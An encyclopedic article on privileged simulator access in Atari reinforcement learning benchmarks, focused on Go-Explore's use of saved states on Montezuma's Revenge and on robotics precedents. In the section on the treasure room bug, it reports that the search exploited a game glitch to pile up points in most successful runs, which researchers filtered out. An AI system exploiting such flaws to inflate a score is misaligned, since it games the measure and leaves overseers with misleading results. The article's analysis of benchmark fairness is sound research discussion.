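# Privileged access to simulator internals in reinforcement learning benchmark claims

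## Emulators, agents and the kinds of access in dispute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually train agents in simulators and compare methods by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks. For more than a decade, one of the main benchmarks has been a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games run in an emulator, a program that reproduces the console's behavior.

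Unlike a physical console, an emulator can save the complete state of a game and load it later, show the contents of the console's memory, and start play from any chosen point. Privileged access means any use of the simulator beyond receiving the normal observation and reward, sending actions and starting a new episode. Researchers disagree over whether the result of an agent trained with privileged access should count as a record on a benchmark where other agents only saw the screen and pressed buttons. The disagreement became prominent in November 2018, when Uber AI Labs announced that Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to saved game states during training, had solved the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In the paper that followed, *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) trace the debate over such resets to their own announcement.

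### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment, here the game, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is positive when something good has happened. An episode is one run of the game from start to end. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network.

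In the standard notation, an agent in state *x* that takes action *a* moves to a next state *x′* with probability P(*x′* | *x*, *a*) and receives a reward *r*. A policy π is measured by its expected total reward over an episode of *H* steps, J(π) = E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_H]. The agent does not know P or the reward rule, and has to find a good policy from the transitions it experiences. In a deterministic environment, P assigns probability 1 to one next state for each state and action, so the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same sequence of states.

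The state contains everything that determines what happens next, and the observation may show only part of it. *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (Bandres, Bonet and Geffner, 2018) points out that two different states in an Atari game can produce the same picture.

During training, the agent plays many episodes while the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. For testing, researchers freeze the policy and average its score over fresh episodes. A benchmark record is normally a test score. Much of the dispute concerns the distinction between training and testing, because an agent can use privileged access throughout training and then play the test without it.

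### What the Arcade Learning Environment exposes

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is the software that turns Atari games into reinforcement learning tasks, and the benchmark is named after it. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced it as a layer on top of Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. ALE is still widely used, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) calls it the field's primary benchmark.

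An ordinary agent needs very little of it. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* lists the 18 joystick actions: do nothing, press fire, or push the stick in one of eight directions, with or without pressing fire. The agent uses one call to send an action and get back a reward, which is the change in the game's score. Another call reports whether the game is over. The example agent in the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* guide plays one episode at random by repeating these two calls.

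The same interface offers a good deal more:

- **Memory.** One command returns the console's entire working memory, 128 bytes. Gymnasium, a library through which researchers run these games, lets them choose those bytes as the agent's observation in place of the picture, according to the Farama Foundation, its maintainer. The bytes come without labels, but researchers have worked out what many of them mean. A notebook on a University of Stuttgart server decodes one moment of Montezuma's Revenge into the room number (15), the character's coordinates (46, 235), the coordinates of an enemy skull (58, 240), the lives remaining and three bytes of score.
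- **Saving and restoring.** One command copies the state of the game and another loads the copy. They come in two versions, which the ALE documentation at JuliaHub distinguishes. The plain copy leaves out the random-number generator, so if the controls have a random element, two continuations from the same save can differ. The "system" copy includes the generator, and the same future then unrolls every time. The documentation calls this unsuitable for planning, presumably because a program that looked ahead from such a copy would foresee its own luck.
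- **Writing.** Since version 0.7.0, from September 2021, researchers have also been able to change the memory directly. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) suggest altering the dynamics of a game as one use.

The games are deterministic unless researchers add randomness. The current default adds it through sticky actions, where the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the one just chosen.

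This access is part of the ALE's design, which supported both learners and planners from the start. A planner tries out possible futures in the emulator before each move. Bandres and colleagues observe that the early planners also used the console's memory, which human players cannot see. A command's presence in the software therefore does not establish whether a record may rely on it.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge became the test of exploration

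In Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer through an underground maze of rooms. The explorer starts on a platform near the top of the first room, and the player earns no points until the explorer collects a key on the far side. To get it, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope, jump again to another platform, climb down to the floor, get past a rolling skull and climb a last ladder. The explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

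This is a sparse reward. A learning algorithm improves a policy by making the actions that preceded a reward more likely, so the agent can't learn from the score until it has touched the key once. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, getting from one reward to the next in this game takes a precise sequence of hundreds of actions.

An agent cannot rely on luck. If only 20 decisions had to be exactly right and the agent chose among the 18 actions at random, its chance of success on one attempt would be 1 in 18²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵. The real game requires less precision, because several actions often have the same effect and the timing has some slack, but random play still scores almost nothing.

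Standard learning algorithms did not do much better. Ecoffet and colleagues report that those without a special exploration method scored 2,500 points or lower, even with up to 22 billion game frames of experience, which is more than eleven years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Before Go-Explore, algorithms with intrinsic motivation, an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, averaged around 11,500 at best, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

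In the same paper, UCT, a well-known planning algorithm, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge even though it could plan directly inside the emulator, because there were too many possible futures to search. Access alone was not enough to solve the game, since an algorithm also had to make good use of it.

Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt the Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. In October 2026, they still listed Montezuma's Revenge as an exploration bottleneck for standard algorithms, both in their version and in the original.

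### Five kinds of access

"Simulator access" can mean several things, and an objection to one may not apply to another. All the examples in the table come from that first room.

| Kind of access | Example | Can researchers confine it to training? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a visited state | The agent once caught the rope. Later attempts load that moment and begin on the rope. | Yes. The finished policy can play from the normal start. A planner that looks ahead before each move needs the power in the test as well. |
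| Resetting to an arbitrary state | A researcher starts the agent beside the key, where it has never been. | Yes, if every test episode begins at the normal start. |
| Reading memory | The program takes the skull's position from the console's memory, not from the picture. | Only if the finished policy works from the screen. |
| Relying on determinism | The skull always rolls the same way, so one recorded list of button presses always gets past it. | Only if the test adds enough randomness to spoil the recording. |
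| Writing to memory or the score | A researcher moves the skull out of the way, or raises the bytes that hold the score. | Changes to the game: yes, if the test uses the original game. A score altered during a test is simply false. |

Some of these kinds of access overlap. In a deterministic game, the agent can get back to the rope without a restore command by restarting and repeating the button presses that led there. A ban on restoring would therefore leave most of the advantage in place if the game stayed deterministic. Arbitrary resets often begin with writing to memory. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes a tool that lets a person pause a game, type a new value into a memory cell and save a snapshot of the emulator. An agent could then start from a situation that no player ever reached.

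Reading memory is also a matter of degree. The rebuilt games of Delfosse and colleagues can give an agent a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. The list covers only what is visible on the screen and omits internal variables such as the counters that make enemies reappear. An agent with that list does not have to interpret pixels, but it receives no information that a person watching the screen could not see.

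It matters a great deal who writes to the emulator's memory. Changing the score bytes is the extreme case. The ALE has a small module for each game, visible in the source code at Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, that calculates the reward from the state of the emulated console, so anyone who changes the stored score can change the reward without playing any better. But researchers also write to memory to make tests stricter. *HackAtari* (2024) presents a set of Atari games altered this way, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses such changes to test whether trained agents understand a game or rely on a shortcut. In one variant of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The experimenter has the write access in this case, and the agent gets no benefit from it.

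### The access models that theorists use

Theorists have studied another form of the same question, asking how many samples an agent needs given the queries it may make to the simulator. The answer depends on the access model, so they define each model exactly. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) distinguish three access models in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*.

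- **Online access** allows ordinary episodes only. The environment picks the initial state, the agent acts until the episode ends, and the only reset leads back to an initial state.
- **Local simulator access** adds one power. The agent may also reset to any state that it has already observed and continue from there.
- **A generative model** answers any query. The agent names a state and an action, whether or not it has ever been in that state, and receives a sample of the next state and the reward.

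Starting states that a researcher picks in advance need a separate definition. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model in which the agent may begin episodes from a supplied distribution μ over states, ideally one that covers the important parts of the environment. Someone other than the agent has then done part of the exploring. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, credits this reset model to Sham Kakade and John Langford.

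A generative model is stronger than a local simulator, which is stronger than online access. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent with a generative model can reproduce an episode of *H* steps by making *H* successive queries. A local simulator cannot replace a generative model, because it cannot start from a state that the agent has never visited.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the gap between a generative model and local access is large. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model as "effectively eliminating the need for exploration". An agent with one could immediately query the simulator for what happens when the explorer touches the key. With local access, the agent has to reach the key through its own play at least once before it can return there directly.

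The generative model is also awkward to provide in practice. Yin and colleagues explain that the agent would have to know which states are possible, for instance which images are valid frames of a video game. The Atari's 128 bytes can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different patterns, and only a tiny fraction of them can occur in play. Local access avoids the problem because it offers only states that have already occurred, and saving a checkpoint is enough to implement it.

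A toy example shows how local access helps exploration. In a corridor of 20 positions, one of 18 actions at each position leads onward and any other ends the episode. An agent that plays at random from the entrance needs about 10²⁵ attempts. An agent with local access can save each new position and resume from there, so it needs at most 18 × 20 = 360 attempts. If the corridor is deterministic, an agent with online access can match that count by repeating the actions that have worked so far, though each attempt takes more steps. If the corridor sometimes changes the agent's action at random, repeating actions no longer works, and the online agent must learn a policy that reliably returns it to where it was, which the agent with saved states doesn't need to do during training.

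All of these definitions concern what the agent may do while it learns, but some policies also need the simulator afterwards. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy non-executable if it has to query the local simulator to choose an action. AlphaGo, the Go program that searches ahead before each move, used the simulator at test time as well as in training. The policies that Mhammedi and colleagues study run without it once training ends. Like Yin and colleagues, they cite Go-Explore as a leading example of learning with local simulator access.

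## How Go-Explore used saved game states on Montezuma's Revenge

Go-Explore relies on local simulator access throughout training, loading saved game states in both phases. In phase 1, it searches a deterministic emulator for a sequence of button presses that scores well. In phase 2, called robustification, it trains a neural network to score as well when the game contains some randomness. The finished network plays from the screen without loading saved states.

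### Phase 1: searching from saved states

Ecoffet and colleagues designed the search around two faults that they suspected in intrinsic motivation, which they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area. The bonus for reaching an unfamiliar place shrinks with every visit. Suppose an agent explores half of one wing of the maze, then wanders into another wing and uses up the bonuses there. The bonuses that led to the edge of the first wing are already gone, and the agent's network has probably lost the ability to get back there, so the agent never finishes exploring that wing.

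Derailment is an agent's failure to return to a state it has already reached. Agents explore by taking some random actions, and these same actions throw them off a long, precise route. An agent that acts at random 1% of the time makes 300 decisions without a random action in only about 5% of attempts.

Saved states deal with both faults. The program keeps a list of the places it has reached, and returning to one of them takes no actions that could go wrong. This list is the archive. Its entries are cells, groups of similar game states that the search treats as one place. The archive begins with a single cell, the explorer's starting position, and the search then repeats four steps:

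1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for promising cells.
2. Load the emulator state saved with that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add every new cell reached on the way. If the search reached a known cell by a better route, replace the old entry.

An entry holds the button presses that lead to the cell from the start of the game, the saved emulator state, the score so far and the length of the route. A route is better if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

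Because step 3 is very likely to repeat the previous action, the explorer tends to run or climb in one direction for a second or more instead of jittering on the spot. The program makes one decision every four emulator frames, so a burst of 100 actions lasts just under seven seconds and includes only about five fresh draws. The burst ends early if the explorer loses a life.

In the first room, one early burst might carry the explorer onto the ladder, and that position then becomes a cell. A later burst starts on the ladder and happens to reach the rope, and another starts on the rope. Each difficult step therefore has to succeed by luck only once. Phase 1 produces a recording. It uses no neural network, and the program learns nothing about how to climb or jump.

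In a deterministic game the program could also have replayed the recorded button presses, but loading the saved state takes far fewer frames.

### What counts as the same place

Almost every frame of the game differs slightly from every other, so an archive of exact states would become unmanageably large. Ecoffet and colleagues tried two ways of grouping the states.

One way to group frames into cells is to shrink them. The program converts each frame to greyscale, reduces it to 11 pixels by 8 and keeps only eight levels of brightness. Frames that produce the same reduced image belong to the same cell. The cell usually stays the same if the explorer moves a pixel or two, but entering a different room almost always changes it.

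Ecoffet and colleagues say this version uses no domain knowledge, meaning game-specific facts supplied by people. That is true of the cell's contents, but they chose the picture size and the number of brightness levels by trying many settings and keeping the best. With the settings that worked on Montezuma's Revenge, the search reached 22 rooms of the game Pitfall but found no reward.

The other kind of cell uses domain knowledge, because people decided in advance which facts about the game were worth exploring. It records the level, the room, the explorer's position on a coarse grid, the keys the explorer holds, and the rooms those keys came from. A short hand-written program extracted these facts from the screen image, not from the console's memory. States that differ only in other details, such as the skull's position, share a cell.

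### How the search chooses a cell

In the version without domain knowledge, the choice depends on three counts: how often the search has chosen the cell, how often it has chosen it since that last led to a discovery, and how often it has seen the cell while exploring. Each count *v* adds this amount to the cell's score:

*w* · (1 / (*v* + 0.001))^*p* + 0.00001

Here *w* is the weight of that count and *p* is 0.5, which amounts to a square root. The published weights for Montezuma's Revenge are 0.1 for times chosen, 0 for times chosen since the last discovery and 0.3 for times seen. Every cell also gets 1 point outright. Leaving out the tiny constant at the end, the score is

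score = 1 + 0.1 / √(chosen + 0.001) + 0.3 / √(seen + 0.001)

and the chance of choosing a cell is its score divided by the total for the archive.

Suppose the search has just found the rope. It has never chosen that cell and has seen it once, so the cell's score is 1 + 3.16 + 0.30 = 4.46. It has chosen the starting platform 100 times and seen it 2,500 times, so the platform's score is 1 + 0.010 + 0.006, or about 1.02. The rope is therefore 4.4 times as likely as the platform to be the next starting point.

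Most of that advantage disappears after the search has chosen the rope once, because the middle term drops from 3.16 to 0.10 and the score falls to 1.40 or less. In practice, the search tries new cells early and chooses among the rest of the archive almost evenly. If the rope were the only new cell beside 1,000 old ones like the platform, it would have about a 0.4% chance of being chosen per draw. The program draws 100 cells at a time, so the rope would have roughly a one in three chance of being chosen in the next batch.

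When the program finds a better route to a cell, it resets the two counts of how often the cell has been chosen, since the new route may lead somewhere the old one did not. It does not reset the count of how often the cell has been seen.

With domain knowledge, the formula gives all three counts a weight of 0 and instead adds points for gaps around a cell in the archive. Each cell starts with 1 point. It gets 0.3 more for each missing neighbour to the left or right, 0.1 for each one missing above or below, and 10 if the archive has no cell at the same spot with more keys. The program then divides the total by 10 for each level that the cell lies behind the furthest level reached. A cell that is missing one neighbour to the side and has no counterpart with more keys scores 1 + 0.3 + 10 = 11.3, and the same cell one level back scores 1.13. The human-supplied facts therefore define what counts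 as a place and also steer the search toward doors and new levels.

Without domain knowledge, the search solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, each 1.2 billion game frames long, and visited an average of 35 rooms. With domain knowledge, all 50 runs solved at least seven levels and visited an average of 238 rooms, in half as many frames. The search ran in the deterministic game, so these figures are not test scores.

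### The treasure room bug

Each level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing until the game moves the explorer to the next level. Human players knew a way to stay in the room. According to Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page on the game's oddities, a player who keeps pushing against the right side of the room until the music stops will not fall through the floor. The player can then collect treasure indefinitely but can never leave, so the page calls this a curse.

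The random search also found this bug, and the highest-scoring route exploited it in 51 of the 57 runs that solved level 1. Ecoffet and colleagues did not want the bug to inflate their results, so they removed those routes before phase 2. They kept only routes that had reached the highest level in the archive, because an explorer stuck in a treasure room can't get to the next level. This filter relies on the level number, which is domain knowledge that the search did not have in these runs. In the runs with domain knowledge, none of the best routes used the bug, because the search strongly preferred cells on the newest level.

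A player can perform the trick with a joystick, without privileged access. But saved states probably made it easier to find, because the program could try many times from inside the treasure room without replaying the level each time.

### Phase 2: learning the game backward

A recording from phase 1 is brittle. If the skull is a few pixels from where it was during the recording, the same button presses can send the explorer into it. Phase 2 has to turn the recording into a policy that reacts to what is on the screen.

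In Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen had developed at OpenAI. OpenAI announced it on 4 July 2018 in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, and a paper followed in December. The algorithm needs a demonstration, which is a recording of good play together with the emulator's state at each moment.

Training starts near the end of the demonstration. In OpenAI's example, the program places the explorer right in front of the first key, where one jump earns the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the agent from there. Once the agent reliably gets the key, the program moves the start back to halfway up the last ladder, then to the point before the jump over the skull, then to the rope, and eventually to the game's normal starting point. At each stage the agent has only a short new stretch to learn,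 because it can already play most of what follows.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018), the program moves the starting point earlier in the demonstration when at least 20% of attempts equal or beat the demonstrator's score on the remaining part of the game. The agent does not have to copy the demonstrator's actions, so it can find a better way to play. Before each attempt, the program fills the network's memory of recent play with a short stretch of the demonstration.

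Their analysis of a toy problem, similar to the corridor described earlier, shows why this helps. An agent walks along a cliff of *N* positions, with one safe and one fatal action at each and a reward only at the end. Starting from the beginning, the agent needs on the order of 2^*N* random steps to reach the reward once. Working backward, it has *N* positions to learn, each taking up to *N* steps, so the total grows with *N*². For 20 positions, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400. A simulation confirmed both growth rates. The July announcement had given a lower estimate for the backward method, with steps growing only in proportion to *N*.

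### The result from one human demonstration

Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. They were novices and used a tool that let them rewind the game and undo mistakes. Their recording scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, the agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up extra diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature its trainers had not known about.

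The game was deterministic in that test, and the only randomness was a small amount in the agent's choice of actions. The score held up well when Salimans and Chen added random no-ops, which force the agent to do nothing for up to 30 actions at the start. With sticky actions, the average fell to about 10,000. Training required too many resources for them to measure how consistent the method was, but the July announcement reported that results varied substantially from run to run and that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed. On Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked for the full curriculum.

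Almost five months before Go-Explore, OpenAI presented a score of 74,500 as better than any previously published result, using a method that reset the emulator throughout training. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that methods that imitate a demonstration generally need less control over the environment than theirs, because they always start from the beginning of the game and do not need the full game states from the recording.

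### How Go-Explore adapted it

Go-Explore replaces the human demonstration with recordings from its own search. Salimans and Chen's agent relied on arbitrary resets, because it began episodes in states that people had reached but it had not. Go-Explore uses only local simulator access, because in phase 1 the program had already reached every state it later starts from.

Robustification, the second phase, still has to load those states, so it relies on the simulator just as the search does, as Alex Irpan pointed out in a blog post on 27 November 2018. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), which announced the method, had described emulator access as a way to make it faster, not as a requirement. That holds for phase 1, where replaying the same button presses leads to the same place. It is harder to defend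 for phase 2 once sticky actions make the game random, because a replay no longer reliably reaches the chosen starting point. The researchers would have to switch the randomness off for the replay and on again afterward, which also requires control over the simulator.

Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded in only 40% of their attempts to train from a single recording that solved level 1. Because a search can produce as many recordings as needed, they changed the algorithm to learn from ten at once, each from a separate run. All five attempts then succeeded. They also lowered the threshold from 20% to 10% for moving the start, and kept sticky actions on throughout this phase. Training took 4.35 billion game frames on average, several times as many as the search.

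### The sequence of claims

Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore on 26 November 2018. Without domain knowledge, its networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly above the average for human experts. With domain knowledge, they averaged 469,209. Lehman and colleagues compared both figures with a previous record of 11,347, set by Random Network Distillation, an intrinsic-motivation method.

According to the headline, Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. The game has three distinct levels, and the later ones are nearly identical to the third, so Lehman and colleagues counted the game as solved if a network reliably finished level 3. Only the version with domain knowledge did that. In the 2019 paper, all five networks trained without it finished level 1, and only one also finished level 2.

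The November test used only random no-ops. As Irpan noted, the previous record came from a test that also included sticky actions, so the comparison was uneven. Lehman and colleagues said in a 3 December update that they had not been aware of a shift to the newer condition, and they published retests with sticky actions that month. The January 2019 paper and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) used both kinds of randomness. The 2021 scores below come from the *Nature* paper's preprint.

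| Date | Source | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge | Randomness in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | Lehman and colleagues | 35,410 | 469,209 | Random no-ops |
| January 2019 | Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,763 | 666,474 | Random no-ops and sticky actions |
| 2021 | Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | Random no-ops and sticky actions |

All the scores in the table are averages from a few trained networks, and the spread is wide. The 95% confidence interval for the 666,474 average runs from 461,016 to 915,557.

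In the introduction to the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues also added a condition missing from the original announcement. All their claims about solving the game and setting records assume that randomness is required during testing but that training may be deterministic. They had already acknowledged in the December update that Go-Explore had not been tried on a version of the game with randomness in training, where Random Network Distillation still held the record.

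### What the highest scores measure

The scores with domain knowledge are so high mainly because the game repeats itself. In the 2019 experiments, the recordings stopped at the end of level 3, with scores between 35,200 and 51,900 points. The networks trained on them continued through the nearly identical levels that followed and solved 49.7 levels on average, or about 13,400 points a level. Many of their games ended only because of a limit of 400,000 game frames, a little under two hours of play. With the limit removed, the best run lasted 28.7 hours and scored 18,003,200, compared with a human world record of 1,219,200. Because exploration was over by the end of level 3, a score this high mostly reflects how long a network can survive on familiar levels.

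The scores without domain knowledge barely changed between 2019 and 2021, although the method did. The program now set the size and brightness levels of the shrunken picture automatically and revised them during the search to spread recent frames evenly over a suitable number of cells. A simpler rule for choosing cells gave each one a weight of 1 / √(seen + 1). These changes removed most of the tuning to one game, and Ecoffet and colleagues applied the same method to eleven games. By then they also had a version that returns to cells by playing instead of loading saved states.

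Unlike the earlier claims, the 2021 claims defined "solved" as scoring above average human performance, which is 4,753 points on Montezuma's Revenge, so the version without domain knowledge also qualified. The researchers also had to patch the Arcade Learning Environment, because the game's score counter rolls over at one million and the environment had treated this as a loss of a million points. The average score of 1,731,645 was possible only with this patch.

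## The case that simulator access during training is fair

Ecoffet and colleagues, who built Go-Explore, give the fullest defence of it. They start from what researchers want to use reinforcement learning for, and conclude that a method may use everything a simulator offers during training as long as the finished policy works without it.

### The argument from training in simulation

As premises and a conclusion, the argument in their 2019 paper looks like this:

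1. For the foreseeable future, most applications of reinforcement learning will train in a simulator before the policy goes to work in the real world. Current algorithms need enormous amounts of experience and sometimes take unsafe actions, so learning directly on a robot is slow and can damage it.
2. Simulators are available for many of these applications, and researchers can make them deterministic and restore their saved states.
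3. The user wants a final policy that copes reliably with randomness, and has "no principled reason to care" whether training began without any.
4. Atari games are stand-ins for such applications.

On this view, a method may turn off an Atari game's randomness and load saved states during training, as long as the finished policy passes a test with randomness turned on.

The claims about simulators are mostly matters of fact. A program's random number generator starts from a chosen value, called the seed, and produces the same numbers every time it starts from the same seed.

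The argument depends mainly on its premise about the user. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that looks for survivors after a natural disaster. A rescue team needs the robot to find people and does not care whether its simulated training included gusts of wind. In the December 2018 update to the original announcement, Lehman and colleagues described making simulators deterministic as a way to solve previously unsolved problems, and asked, "Why wouldn't we want to do that?"

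Other benchmark users, such as researchers comparing two scores, may want to know which learning method is better. For them, how each policy was trained matters a great deal. The objections to Go-Explore's record are based on this concern.

Ecoffet and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish problems that involve randomness only when the policy is in use from problems where the algorithm must also handle randomness while learning. The second kind includes training a robot in the real world because no adequate simulator exists, and research into how animals learn. Determinism and saved states don't help with these problems. Since an Atari game could represent either kind, they propose two versions of the benchmark, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in both training and testing.

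Although that proposal weakens the original announcement, it strengthens the general case, because the case no longer depends on what the benchmark's designers intended, only on whether the test-only version is worth having.

### Loading a state as a shortcut

Lehman and colleagues list three ways to return to a cell: load the saved state, replay the button presses that led there, or use a goal-conditioned policy, which is a controller trained to reach a specified state. On Montezuma's Revenge, the program solved the first level 45 times faster by loading states than by replaying button presses.

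In online discussion of the announcement, defenders of Go-Explore turned this into a more general argument. If a network can learn to return reliably to a chosen state, loading that state only saves computation, because the agent could have reached it anyway. Researchers do not usually disqualify a result because someone found a more efficient way to compute it.

The argument depends on whether such a network can be built. In November 2018, Lehman and colleagues had only planned to build one. By 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues had built one that could handle randomness throughout training. Because a distant cell is too hard to reach in one go, the network followed the chain of cells that had led there before, one at a time. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, above the previous record and average human performance on each game.

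This largely meets the condition, although the experiments used only cells defined with domain knowledge. The two methods are still not equivalent. On Montezuma's Revenge, the 2021 version that loaded states and used domain knowledge scored almost 18 times as much as the version that returned by playing, though the two also differ in how they explore and train. Returning by playing taught the network skills, and exploring with those skills eventually discovered more than four times as many cells as taking random actions.

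The planners scored 0 with the same simulator access, which is also evidence that Go-Explore's search method contributed to its score. It is weaker evidence that Go-Explore belongs in the same ranking as agents without that access.

### Robots that train with extra information

Robotics is the main precedent for judging a policy by how it performs after training. For years, robotics researchers have trained policies with information that the robot will not have once deployed.

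*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robot arm to handle a block using camera images. The method trains two networks together: an actor that chooses the arm's movements and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor's choices. The critic received the true state of the simulation, including the exact positions and velocities of the arm and the block, while the actor received only images with depth information. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so it can operate without the privileged information.

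On a physical arm, the actor succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up the block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. When both networks had trained on images alone, the arm failed all 15 attempts. Five attempts per task is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. The extra information was not enough on its own, because policies trained with it but without random changes to textures, lighting and camera position also failed every attempt on the real arm.

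*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives the privileged information to a separate teacher. The teacher learned to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an overhead map of the lanes, the traffic lights, and every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. It then trained a student that received images from one forward-facing camera, its speed, and simple directions such as "turn left".

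Giving the teacher a map from the simulator separates learning to act from learning to see, so the teacher can concentrate on driving. It can then supply the right action in any situation the student gets into, including those caused by mistakes a recorded expert would never have made. Chen, Zhou and colleagues say openly that the teacher cheats by using this map and that the student does not.

This is the robotics precedent closest to the Atari dispute, because it led to a benchmark record. The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and it set a new record on NoCrash, a harder benchmark in the same simulator. As on Atari, the tests took place entirely in simulation.

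*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea outdoors to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The teacher received the exact shape of the ground and the points where each foot touched it. The student received only readings from joint sensors and a motion sensor, and had to infer the terrain from the recent history of those readings. When Lee and colleagues first tried to train such a network without a teacher, it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time.

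The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the finished student walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water. At a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, it controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure. This strongly supports the premise about the user, since someone who needed a robot to cross a collapsed building would not turn this one down because its teacher had seen the terrain map.

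Simulator access during training is now routine. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) calls teacher-student training a common approach for legged robots. RSL-RL, a software library built around the algorithms most widely used in robotics (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), supports distillation, in which a student learns to copy a teacher. In *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), a teacher with privileged information trains a humanoid's student policy, which relies on a depth camera and the robot's body sensors.

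The field also has a clear rule that the policy being evaluated must not use privileged information. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the student is the policy that has to pass the final evaluation, and researchers must take care that no privileged measurement reaches it by accident. In Go-Explore, too, the final network plays from the screen.

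The driving and walking examples, however, only partly match the dispute over saved states. The teachers had extra observations, but their students still had to reach each situation by acting, and the teacher-student method itself does not require a simulator to save or load a state.

### Robots that train from saved or chosen states

Some robotics work does reset the simulator to a chosen state during training. Pinto and colleagues did so in an early and much-cited example of privileged observations. For their simulated picking task, they recorded one state in which the gripper already held the block, and started half of the training episodes there.

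Ecoffet and colleagues called robotics a natural domain for restoring simulator states, and in 2021 they tried it on a simulated arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earned a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames. Their method, Go-Explore, found solutions for all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. The team did not test the policies on a physical arm, so the experiment shows that restoring states can help exploration, but not that the result transfers to hardware.

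More recent systems have moved from simulation to real robots. Three of them load states during training, each from a different source.

| System | Where training episodes can start | Success on the real robot | Comparison on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorMan, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) | States that the robot reached earlier in training | 83% | People steering the robot remotely: 80% for experts, 60% for novices |
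| VIRAL, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) | States from 200 demonstrations that people gave in simulation | 54 of 59 attempts (92%) | People steering the robot remotely: 100% for an expert, 73% for a novice |
| OmniReset, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) | States that a program generated | 85% inserting a peg, 56% screwing in a table leg, 15% inserting a drawer | Policies that imitated 100 real demonstrations: about 2% on each task |

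DoorMan is the closest counterpart to Go-Explore. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues credit the 2021 Go-Explore paper as their inspiration. The robot must walk up to a door, open it and go through. Early in training, a robot that grabs the handle without knowing how to turn it mostly gets penalties for straining its motors or falling over, so it learns to avoid the handle.

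During training, DoorMan saves a snapshot of the robot and the door whenever the robot enters a new stage of the task, and keeps the latest 100. Later episodes start either from the normal starting point or from one of these snapshots. DoorMan therefore needs only local simulator access, like Go-Explore. People defined the stages using the positions of the handle and the hinge, much as they defined the cells in the version of Go-Explore that uses domain knowledge.

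The teacher in DoorMan also knows the exact position of the door and the forces on the robot's hands. The student works from a color camera and the robot's own body sensors, and was tested on real doors it had never seen. It succeeded about as often as the expert operators and was faster.

VIRAL's humanoid walks between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another. Its training relies on arbitrary resets to moments in human demonstrations, as Salimans and Chen's did on Montezuma's Revenge. In simulation, the teacher succeeded less than 10% of the time without the resets and nearly 95% of the time with them.

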